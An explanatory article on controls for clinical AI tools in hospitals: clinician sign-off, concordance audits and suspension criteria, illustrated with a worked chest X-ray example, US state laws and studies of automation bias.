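# Preventive, detective and corrective controls for clinical AI: sign-off, concordance audits and suspension criteria

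## What are preventive, detective and corrective controls in clinical AI?

A control is a measure that makes errors less likely or less harmful. Hospitals that use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate or draft notes need controls because the software makes mistakes that can affect patients. Controls fall into three kinds according to when they act. A preventive control acts before an error reaches the patient's record or care. A detective control reveals errors, or falling performance, after they have occurred. A corrective control limits the harm and restores safe operation once someone knows about the problem.

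Clinical AI includes image tools, risk-prediction tools and drafting tools. Image tools analyse X-rays, CT scans or tissue slides. Detection tools mark suspected abnormalities on the image, and triage tools move suspicious scans up the queue so that a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) sees them sooner. Risk-prediction tools combine vital signs, blood results and diagnoses from the patient's record into a score, such as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours, and send an alert when the score passes a threshold. Drafting tools use language models to turn a recorded consultation into a clinic note, or a radiologist's findings into a report, which the clinician then edits. Each type of tool makes different errors. An image tool can miss a fracture or mark a healthy bone. A risk-prediction tool can send alerts too late to help, or so often that nurses stop looking at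 them. A drafting tool can produce a fluent sentence about a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

Much of the work of controlling these errors falls to the hospital. *AI Governance*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a "flipped" responsibility in which the health system, rather than the vendor or the regulator, is accountable for validating the AI. IHI also wants health systems to govern documentation software, even though it classes such software as non-clinical.

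### From auditing to information security

The classification predates clinical AI software and comes from internal control, the part of auditing that deals with how an organisation keeps its records and transactions reliable. By the early 1970s, companies had moved much of their billing and payroll onto computers, and program rules were replacing approvals that clerks used to give by hand. *Computer Controls and Audit, Management Summary Edition* (1973), a guide from the accounting firm Touche Ross, starts from the premise that nobody can keep every error out of such a system. A company therefore needs preventive controls, which stop errors or unauthorised transactions from occurring, and detective controls, which find the ones that get through.

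Touche Ross did not treat corrective controls as a separate class. It included correction among the purposes of detective controls, which were also meant to help locate the cause of an error and identify where better training or a change to the system would prevent another. The firm told system designers to specify what staff should do after an error or a failure. It also noted that corrections go wrong more often than original entries, so they should be checked at least as strictly. Much the same applies when a hospital amends a report or installs a repaired version of a tool.

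The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, still uses only two classes, preventive and detective, in its current rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO writes that they differ mainly in timing: a preventive control avoids an unintended event before it happens, and a detective control discovers and corrects it afterwards. A detective control is only as effective as the corrective action is prompt. That action may address the event itself or the weakness in the process that led to it. In a hospital, this would mean correcting one patient's wrong report or fixing the software that produced it.

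Information security made correction a separate class of control. The *Handbook of Information Security Management* defines corrective controls as those that either remedy the circumstances that allowed a violation or restore the state before it, and says they don't fit clearly under prevention or detection. *Control Functions*, a handbook chapter on security risk, treats the threefold split as the most basic one and reviews other writers' refinements, such as adding deterrent controls to discourage attackers or dividing correction into response and recovery. ISO/IEC's international catalogue of security controls, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), gives its controls several attributes, including type. The audit firm Schellman explains the types by timing: preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs, and corrective controls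 after it.

The security definitions are an imperfect fit for medicine. They are based on a threat, often a person trying to break in, and a breach is a distinct event. Clinical AI usually has no attacker, and it is wrong about some share of patients every day, even when it works as well as the manufacturer promised. A detective control in a hospital therefore has to find individual wrong outputs and also notice when their share rises. Payroll in 1973 is arguably a closer analogy, because it involved many routine items and a small but steady number of errors. The separate class for corrective controls in security is still worth adopting, because discovering that a tool has got worse and taking it out of use are different jobs, often done by different people.

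ISO/IEC also add, in a note to their definition, that a control may not have the effect people intended or assumed. For example, an "approved" box on a screen is not evidence that ticking it helps anyone catch errors.

### The label depends on which error is meant

Whether a control comes before or after an error, and so counts as preventive or detective, depends on which error is meant. Suppose that software marks a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, but the lung is fine. The radiologist disagrees and deletes the mark, and the report goes out correct. This is sign-off, a qualified clinician's recorded acceptance, correction or rejection of an AI output before it takes effect. Here sign-off detected an error the software had already made, the wrong mark, and prevented a later one, a wrong report.

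The auditing texts also disagree about how to classify sign-off. Touche Ross regarded controls over a system's output as mainly detective, which would make sign-off a detective control. GAO describes authorisation, by signature or some other express approval, as the main way to ensure that only valid transactions go ahead, which in effect makes it a preventive control.

The most useful convention for a hospital is to classify controls by whether they act before or after an error reaches the patient's record or care. Sign-off is then preventive, because it happens before that point. A hospital that lists sign-off under both prevention and detection still has only one control, and both entries fail together if its radiologists start approving outputs without properly checking them.

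Even under this convention, sign-off can prevent one harm and come too late to prevent another. A triage tool reorders the queue before any clinician has looked at the scans. If it fails to flag a collapsed lung, the scan isn't moved up. A careful radiologist who opens it four hours later will report it correctly, but the patient will have gone four hours without treatment. Risk alerts raise a similar problem because they often go straight to the ward, with no draft for anyone to approve first.

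Other common controls sort as follows, though most of them have a second face.

| Control | What happens | Kind | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Only authorised, trained staff can run the tool or change its settings | Preventive | Access logs also help to find misuse afterwards |
| Local testing before launch | Staff run the tool on the hospital's own past cases | Preventive | The test detects faults in the tool |
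| Drift alerts | Staff get a warning when inputs or results depart from their usual pattern | Detective | An early warning can come before any wrong report |
| Incident reports | Staff report an error that harmed a patient or nearly did | Detective | A near miss is an error that some other control stopped |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The hospital reinstates the last version that worked | Corrective | Rollback also prevents the faulty version's next errors |

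In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) describe how several of these controls would work in radiology. Before launch, the hospital tests the tool on a sample of its own cases covering its range of patients, scanner models and diseases, because developers often test on limited datasets that may not resemble the hospital's patients. During use, automatic checks confirm that each scan is of the right type, shows the right part of the body and is good enough to analyse. The system also checks its outputs, and when one fails, it withholds that output and passes the case to a clinician with the reason. Cardoso and colleagues also want a log of which version of the model produced each result. Without it, rollback is of limited use, because nobody could tell which patients' results came from the faulty version. They discuss incidents mainly in terms of the manufacturer's duty to track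 them, whereas IHI tells health systems to set up their own harm reporting, with clear routes for escalation.

Auditors tend to favour prevention. GAO gave it new emphasis in the 2025 revision, and Touche Ross argued that controls early in a process limit the damage and the number of checks needed later. The firm also warned that people are likely to ignore excessive or badly designed controls. That warning deserves some weight in a radiology department, where a preventive check may take a few seconds of a specialist's attention hundreds of times a day.

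### An example: 1,000 chest X-rays a month

An invented hospital makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Each month it takes 1,000 chest X-rays, or radiographs, and runs every one through a tool that looks for pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. Twenty of the radiographs show one. The results for a typical month look like this:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
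|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the radiograph | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's flags that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27%, which means nearly three in four flags are false.

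That last figure looks like the mark of a bad tool, and it mostly reflects how rare the condition is. Five per cent of a large healthy group is more people than 90% of a small sick one. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

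With a prevalence of 2%, this comes to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If the hospital used the same tool only on patients with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and one in ten of them had a pneumothorax, the value would be 67%. Even at 27%, a flag is quite informative, because it raises the chance of a pneumothorax from 2%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%.

Overall accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, is a poor guide here. The tool is right on 949 of 1,000 radiographs, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 980 but miss every collapsed lung.

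The hospital can also influence these numbers. Image tools of this kind typically compute a score and flag any image above a threshold, and Cardoso and colleagues see local testing as the time to try different thresholds. Suppose a lower threshold caught one more pneumothorax a month, raising sensitivity to 95%, but reduced specificity to 90%. The radiologists would then get 98 false flags instead of 49, and the positive predictive value would drop to 16%. Whether finding one more patient is worth 49 more false flags is a clinical judgement that depends partly on how likely the radiologist was to spot the pneumothorax unaided.

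All of these figures depend on knowing which 20 patients really had a pneumothorax. That requires a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth about a case. For a collapsed lung, it might be a CT scan, the patient's later course or the verdict of an expert panel. In ordinary practice, few of the 1,000 patients will have a CT scan in the same week, so a real hospital can fill in only part of the table. For a drafted note, the nearest equivalent is probably the recording of the consultation. Risk predictions are harder to check because treatment can change the outcome. If an alert leads to prompt treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the alert is recorded as a false alarm, although it may have been right and useful. Cardoso and colleagues warn more generally of feedback loops between an AI's recommendations and the outcomes that follow.

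The table is also a snapshot. Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs or performance, and Cardoso and colleagues distinguish three sources of it. The data can change, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner. The way the disease presents can change. Diagnostic standards can also change. If radiologists stopped reporting very small pneumothoraces, for example, some of the tool's correct flags would become false positives, even though the software and the images were the same.

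Changes in inputs and changes in performance do not always go together. If the hospital began to X-ray more healthy people, so that only 10 radiographs in 1,000 showed a pneumothorax, the positive predictive value would fall from 27% to about 15% even though sensitivity and specificity had not changed. A real decline can be much harder to notice. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss four patients a month instead of two, but the monthly number of flags would only fall from 67 to 65.

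The hospital uses three controls for its tool. The preventive control is sign-off, which requires a radiologist to accept, correct or reject the tool's output on every radiograph before the report enters the record. The detective control is a concordance audit, in which staff regularly compare the tool's outputs with the radiologists' conclusions and review the cases where the two disagree. The corrective control is a set of suspension criteria that the hospital wrote down before launch. If any one of them is met, the hospital takes the tool out of clinical use until a review is complete.

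## What does a sign-off requirement demand in practice?

One of the 67 radiographs that the invented hospital's tool flags each month goes from the X-ray machine to the picture archive, the database from which doctors open scans. Routing software detects the new image, checks that it shows a chest and passes a copy to the tool, which returns a score and a box around the top of the left lung. No clinician has judged this output yet, so the hospital holds it outside the patient's record. A radiologist then opens the radiograph and sees the box. She can accept it, edit it (if the lung has collapsed but the box is in the wrong place) or reject it. The system logs her choice with her name, the time, the original output and the software version. The finding enters the record only after she finishes and signs the report.

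*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with most of these parts. PACS-AI is open-source software installed at six Canadian hospitals. It checks the archive for new studies, usually every minute, and sends each suitable one to the right model. For every run it logs the inputs, outputs, times, model version and what the clinician did with the result. If a model did not run, the clinician's list shows why. Without that explanation, a clinician might take a blank result to mean that the model had found nothing wrong. At the Montreal Heart Institute, where the models assess the heart from X-ray films of its arteries, 92 of 607 jobs failed over nearly seven weeks in summer 2026. In every case the study contained no images of the type the model needs.

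Clinicians in Montreal choose whether to respond to a result. Over 13 weeks they rated 14.9% of the results, whereas a sign-off rule needs a recorded response to every one. The ratings are still a useful guide to what a log should capture. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 concerned a clinically important missed finding, 33 a disputed measurement, 19 the wrong images or the wrong side of the body, and 14 a slow result. A "reject" button alone would not have distinguished between these problems. When a clinician redraws a model's outline, PACS-AI logs the correction with the model version, which Kadoury and colleagues consider a better signal than agreement or disagreement.

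### Who signs, and what they see first

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024) sets out the strictest common standard for who may sign. This working draft for state lawmakers, from the main professional body of US radiologists, reserves imaging AI for a "qualified end-user", a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the tool and is trained in the tool, including how to judge whether its output is valid. The physician must review all relevant output before anyone makes a decision about the patient's care, and must be free to overrule it without pressure from the hospital.

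Requiring signers to be competent without the tool may exclude the people it helps most. One of the Montreal models grades how well the right side of the heart pumps. Kadoury and colleagues report that it raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. But the students with the tool did worse than the cardiologists without it. These figures seem to support the college's rule for sign-off, though a hospital short of specialists could still let less experienced staff use the tool to decide whom to call.

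Reading order is a separate choice. The radiologist can see the AI's box as soon as the image opens, or she can record her own reading before revealing the output. Recording her reading first gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, because she commits to a judgment before she knows what the software found. The log then also holds two largely independent opinions, which makes comparing them later more informative.

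If recording a first reading before opening the software's output added 20 seconds per radiograph, a radiologist who reads 1,000 a month would spend about five and a half more hours on them. Reading first also fits badly with triage, because a radiologist who sees that a scan has jumped to the top of the queue already knows the software flagged it.

### What happens when nobody clicks

Every sign-off screen has a default, which is what happens if the radiologist does nothing. In some designs the AI's finding is already in the draft report and stays there unless she deletes it. In others it sits beside the report until she adds it. If a tired radiologist stops looking at the AI's part of the screen, the first design puts all 49 false flags into patients' records each month, and the second puts in none. With the second she also gets no help from the 18 correct flags, but she still has her own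 reading of the image. Adding by hand seems clearly the safer default for a tool that is wrong in nearly three flags out of four. It also makes the log more trustworthy, because under default acceptance, approving a finding and overlooking it leave the same entry.

A third design blocks the signature until the radiologist has chosen a response. Applying this to every radiograph would require 1,000 clicks a month, 933 of them on an output of "nothing found". Many departments would be tempted to ask for a response only to the flags, but the sign-off log would then contain no record of the tool's two misses. A radiologist who spotted a collapsed lung that the software had overlooked would describe it in her report, and nobody would record an AI error.

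The choice also changes the override statistics. Under the college's model wording, hospitals are to record at least the number or percentage of cases in which a physician overrides the tool. If the invented hospital's radiologists caught every error, they would override 51 of 1,000 outputs (5%) counting all radiographs, or 49 of 67 (73%) counting only flags. The tool and the radiologists are the same in both cases, so an override rate means little unless the hospital says what it counted.

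A sign-off requirement also raises the question of who else can see an output before the radiologist does. PACS-AI writes results back into the picture archive, so clinicians can conveniently find them in a familiar viewer. But emergency and ward doctors commonly open scans from the archive too, and if the hospital gives them access to everything in it, they can act on a result that no radiologist has checked. Early access could help a doctor treating a breathless patient at night, who would want to know immediately that software suspects a collapsed lung. However, most such flags are false, and the treatment can involve pushing a tube through the chest wall. A reasonable compromise is to show the output, labelled as unreviewed, only to staff who can read the image themselves.

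If an online portal showed patients the AI's outputs as soon as they arrived, 49 people a month would read that they might have a collapsed lung when they did not.

The hospital still needs the AI's original output after the report is signed. If the final report overwrites the AI's draft, nobody can later establish what the software produced or which errors the radiologist removed. Leaving rejected findings in the main record is also risky because a doctor who reads the file later may mistake one for a diagnosis. Kadoury and colleagues tested a system for heart ultrasound that avoids both problems by storing the AI's report separately from the signed one. The system also compares the two reports for clinically important disagreements.

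### Outputs that take effect without a signature

Some outputs never go through sign-off, such as a triage tool's reordering of the queue. Tessa Cook, a radiologist who chairs the college's informatics commission, says radiologists already use triage tools for bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and acute stroke.

Urgent findings wait in queues even where no AI is used. In *How California should watch medical AI*, Golshani, who reads scans most days and also builds clinical software, describes opening routine outpatient studies to find appendicitis, hip fractures or bleeding inside the skull that neither the patient nor the referring doctor expected. These are the cases where triage could help most and where a missed flag does the most harm.

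At the invented hospital, the tool flags about one radiograph in 15. If it missed a patient's collapsed lung while 15 other scans were waiting behind, that patient would lose one place in the queue on average, a delay of a few minutes compared with having no tool. The larger danger is probably that staff come to treat unflagged scans as safe and let the unflagged queue grow. Sign-off can't prevent that, but a hospital can set a maximum waiting time for every scan, flagged or not.

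The Montreal system has a similar effect through a live list, which uses its outputs to pick out patients with probable poor heart function for an early ultrasound and a treatment review. A clinician still interprets the ultrasound, but the AI has influenced who gets one early. The college's wording covers this only if placing a patient on the list counts as a decision about care. If it does, a physician would have to review each output before the list changed, which would defeat the purpose of a live list.

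Autonomous tools issue results that no clinician has read. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one, IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. With no clinician to sign off each result, errors have to be prevented earlier, through testing before launch, strict limits on which patients the tool may assess and automatic rejection of poor images.

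From January 1, 2027, a California law known as AB 1979 bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that only licensed professionals may legally perform. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed human being may practise medicine in the state, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. A hospital that let software issue chest X-ray reports without a doctor's review would therefore almost certainly be breaking the law. Retinal screening is a less clear case, because advice to see an eye specialist may or may not count as a diagnosis. The law makes no exception for FDA-authorised devices.

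### Notes and messages

An AI-drafted clinic note is harder to check before signing than a flag on a radiograph, because the flag is one claim that can be compared with the image on the same screen, while the note contains dozens of claims about a conversation that has already ended. Suppose a note makes 40 statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At that rate, 20 consecutive notes would be very unlikely to be free of errors, so a clinician who finds nothing to correct in them has probably not read them closely.

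Unlike the radiologist, the clinician was present at the consultation, so her memory of it serves as an independent first reading if she signs soon afterwards. That memory is much less useful at the end of a day with 20 patients. Checking also takes time. Reading 20 notes of 400 words at 240 words a minute takes about 33 minutes a day, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If the draft leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned, the clinician sees nothing on the screen to reject. The clinician could notice the gap only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording, and a hospital that deletes its recordings after sign-off cannot use them to check for omissions later.

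Drafting tools also make acceptance the default, since the text stands unless somebody changes it. Starting from a blank page would defeat the software's purpose. Radiology is moving the same way, and Cook describes models that can produce entire draft reports for radiologists to review. A radiologist who edits one is in much the same position as a doctor editing a note, except that she can still look at the image. Having her record her main findings before the draft appears is a partial remedy.

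Messages to patients have fewer safeguards after sign-off than radiology reports do. The treating doctor reads a radiology report and may notice that a wrong finding doesn't fit the patient. When a nurse approves an AI-drafted reply about whether to stop taking a tablet, the next person to read it is the patient. The nurse may never have met that patient, so checking the draft properly means opening the record, which can take longer than writing two sentences from scratch.

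### What the rules require

In May 2026 the Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), after a public comment period on a draft. AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* gave September 26, 2025 as the deadline for comments. SIIM (2026) calls the parameter the field's first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI in clinical work. According to the ACR's announcement, imaging facilities are asked to have a governance group, an inventory of tools with their versions and intended uses, local acceptance testing, monitoring with stop rules, and privacy protections that include access controls and logging. A sign-off system depends on several of these, since a log entry that names version 3.2, for example, is of little help if nobody knows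 when the hospital installed it.

The parameter is professional guidance that hospitals are not legally required to follow, but they have some incentives to do so. Facilities that use AI responsibly can earn a designation from the American College of Radiology, and Cook writes that a committee is developing formal accreditation for imaging AI. The college's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards* provides for a review of each document within five years. This one is therefore due for review by 2031, though the college will probably need to review it sooner.

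State law is binding, but it requires less review than one might expect. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires written and spoken messages about a patient's health that are produced by generative AI to carry a disclaimer saying so and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as any message that a licensed or certified health care provider, not necessarily a doctor, has "read and reviewed".

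AB 3030 thus exempts reviewed messages from the disclaimer, and a hospital may instead send unreviewed messages with a label. This is a reasonable disclosure rule, but it can weaken protection against errors because the law does not define "reviewed" or require any record of the review. A nurse who skims a draft for three seconds can remove the one warning that might have prompted the patient to double-check.

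Texas comes closer to a real duty. Senate Bill 1188, enacted by the Texas Legislature, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, only if the practitioner reviews all records created with AI. The review must meet Texas Medical Board standards, and the practitioner must also disclose the use of AI. Physicians had to comply from September 1, 2025, according to Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. Those who don't can face fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

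As first introduced in the Texas Legislature, the bill required practitioners to check AI information for accuracy "before entering" it in the patient's electronic record, which would have made review a preventive control. The enacted text has no such deadline. A doctor who reads the week's AI-drafted records on Friday afternoon might well comply, unless the medical board's standards require earlier review, but other staff may already have acted on those records. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a tool that only writes up a conversation, since the condition applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis.

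California's AB 1979 was weakened before it reached the governor. The April text, as described in an earlier edition of the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), barred any clinical decision based solely on the output of a decision-support system. It also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving decisions that drew on such output, which amounted to a sign-off rule. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), calls for health facilities to take "reasonable steps" so that the provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, overstates this as ensuring that the provider exercises judgment. A hospital could arguably satisfy the statute by giving every radiologist a working reject button and enough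 time to use it, even if nobody ever pressed it.

The law also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as automatic reminders. A drafted note that only records what the patient said may be exempt, but one that proposes a diagnosis and a plan probably isn't.

Another California bill, AB 2575, would have protected health workers from retaliation for relying on an AI recommendation or declining to. It would also have stopped developers, and the organisations that select or deploy such systems, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an output was the real cause of the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical and that the state labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Vendors and hospitals can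 therefore still blame a clinician's failure to override an output in court, and a log with the radiologist's name beside every accepted output would support that argument.

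## How many AI errors does clinician sign-off catch?

The number of false findings that get past sign-off is the product of two quantities:

false findings in reports = false flags × share of false flags that clinicians accept

The invented hospital's tool raises 49 false flags a month. If the radiologists accept 10% of them, about five reports a month will describe a collapsed lung that isn't there, rising to about 25 if they accept half. The more sensitive setting considered earlier produces 98 false flags a month, so it would double the number of false findings unless the radiologists accepted a smaller share of the flags.

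A low acceptance share does not prove careful review. A radiologist who rejected every flag without looking would accept no false findings, but she would also discard the 18 correct flags.

Misses need a separate calculation, because the radiologist has nothing to accept or reject. A pneumothorax that the tool missed gets past sign-off when she overlooks it too:

missed findings in reports = AI misses × share of them that clinicians also miss

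Nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to look harder at an unflagged radiograph, and her experience with the tool probably makes her less likely to do so. Nearly three in four of the tool's flags are wrong, but 931 of the 933 radiographs it leaves unflagged (99.8%) show no pneumothorax. After a few months, she has good reason to doubt flags but hardly any to doubt a blank result.

### Experiments with planted errors

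In ordinary practice, nobody knows at the time which AI outputs are wrong. Most of the evidence on how often clinicians accept wrong outputs therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors or choose cases the software got wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

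*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. The table gives the results of both experiments by the readers' level of experience.

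| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the very experienced mammogram readers still lost nearly half their accuracy, while their counterparts in the aneurysm study lost none. The type of advice may explain the difference. An expert can inspect a marked spot on an artery and dismiss it, but a BI-RADS category summarizes a judgment, and the boundaries between categories are unclear, so readers can more easily convince themselves that the next category up is right.

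The aneurysm readers also worked without AI. Compared with those readings, the false marks raised the rate of suspicion among inexperienced readers by 40 percentage points. At 49 false flags a month, that would mean about 20 additional false suspicions, compared with about seven for moderately experienced readers and none for the most experienced. These figures are rough because each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and a suspicion may not become a finding in the signed report. Still, a hospital that leaves night-time sign-off to its most junior radiologists should expect sign-off to catch fewer AI errors at night.

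Dratsch's figures are harder to apply to practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the images without advice, so the drop only compares bad advice with good advice. It's unclear whether the experiment understates or overstates the problem. Readers who see a wrong suggestion nearly every third time ought to become suspicious, which would make it an understatement, but they also knew that no patient was waiting for the result, which may have made them less careful.

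Language models raise the same problem in diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

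Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The 73.3% average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. The course did not fully protect the physicians from faulty advice, and this trial can't show how much it helped because every participant had taken it.

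Some of this may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Bad advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label. In practice, though, a colleague doesn't give an opinion on every one of 1,000 radiographs a month, as an AI tool can.

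### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software flags nothing. Their pilot study involved ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience.

The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. Median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers searched slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop, so readers may also have looked at the right spot but judged it more leniently.

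The readers did better with the tool on the cases it falsely flagged, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

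Another possible explanation is that readers were generally more reluctant to recall women on the second pass. Lower sensitivity and higher specificity both mean that readers called back fewer women, and the AI round always came second, so the design can't fully separate this reluctance from the effect of the software.

### Setting the errors against the benefits

The invented hospital's tool misses 24 pneumothoraces a year. If the radiologists reacted to these misses as Taib's readers did to missed cancers, they would find 71% of them when working without the tool but only 39% when working with it. They would overlook about 15 a year instead of about seven, so the tool's failure to flag these cases would deprive about eight patients a year of a timely diagnosis.

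The tool also correctly flags 216 pneumothoraces a year. If its flags raised the radiologists' detection of those by more than about 3.6 percentage points, the hospital would still find more pneumothoraces with the tool than without it. A large loss of accuracy in an experiment with many planted errors is therefore compatible with a gain in a study of ordinary cases.

Several studies show that clinicians perform better with AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored 75% on written cases with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a customised version of GPT-4. In mammography, Hall (2025) reports a study of 12 radiologists and 150 screening images in which AI raised the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from normal images, by 4%. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time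 did not differ. However, EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes four commercial tools that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds a case but produced more false positives and did not improve accuracy.

An average gain can also hide losses. In a study by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI-drafted reports. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*, their sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without the drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. The range of specificities narrowed from 84.9%–93.4% to 85.2%–87.3%. The best specificity thus fell by six points, which across 980 healthy patients a month would mean about 60 more false findings. The drafts made the radiologists' results more alike, which is a little worrying for a department that wants sign-off to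 provide an independent opinion.

### Less time for each report

Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Mint that an X-ray report used to take as little as 75 seconds. Now that AI drafts the reports, checking and finishing one takes about 45 seconds.

This is one doctor's estimate, and the 30 seconds saved may be mostly dictation time. Dictating less does no harm if the radiologist looks at each scan for just as long. The risk is that the department fills the saved time with more scans until radiologists also spend less time looking at each one. Recording an independent first reading, at the 20 seconds assumed earlier, would use two-thirds of the saving.

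In another study by Hong's group, radiologists approved a growing share of AI drafts without changes as the study went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence. It could equally mean that radiologists were checking less, and the approval figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

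In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) found a more encouraging result. Three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. Final reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

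The study included 30 draft-assisted reports, about half of them starting from a faulty draft, so it could have missed even a fairly large harm. The drafts were also unusually good apart from the planted errors, because GPT-4 had built them from the original radiologists' reports. Real drafting models vary far more in quality. Hong told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that between 5% and 55% of reports contained invented content, depending on the model. If radiologists caught nine in ten such reports, between 0.5% and 5.5% of all reports would still go out with invented content.

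People can catch a large share of errors when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test on 200 reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and the other radiologists found 80%. But many of those errors are visible in the text itself, and the fastest reader spent about 25 seconds per report on proofreading alone.

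*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, or an hour and a half a day for 20 patients. An internist at Northwestern told Mint that she used to spend two to three hours a day typing and now spends half an hour checking, which is 90 seconds per note if she sees 20 patients.

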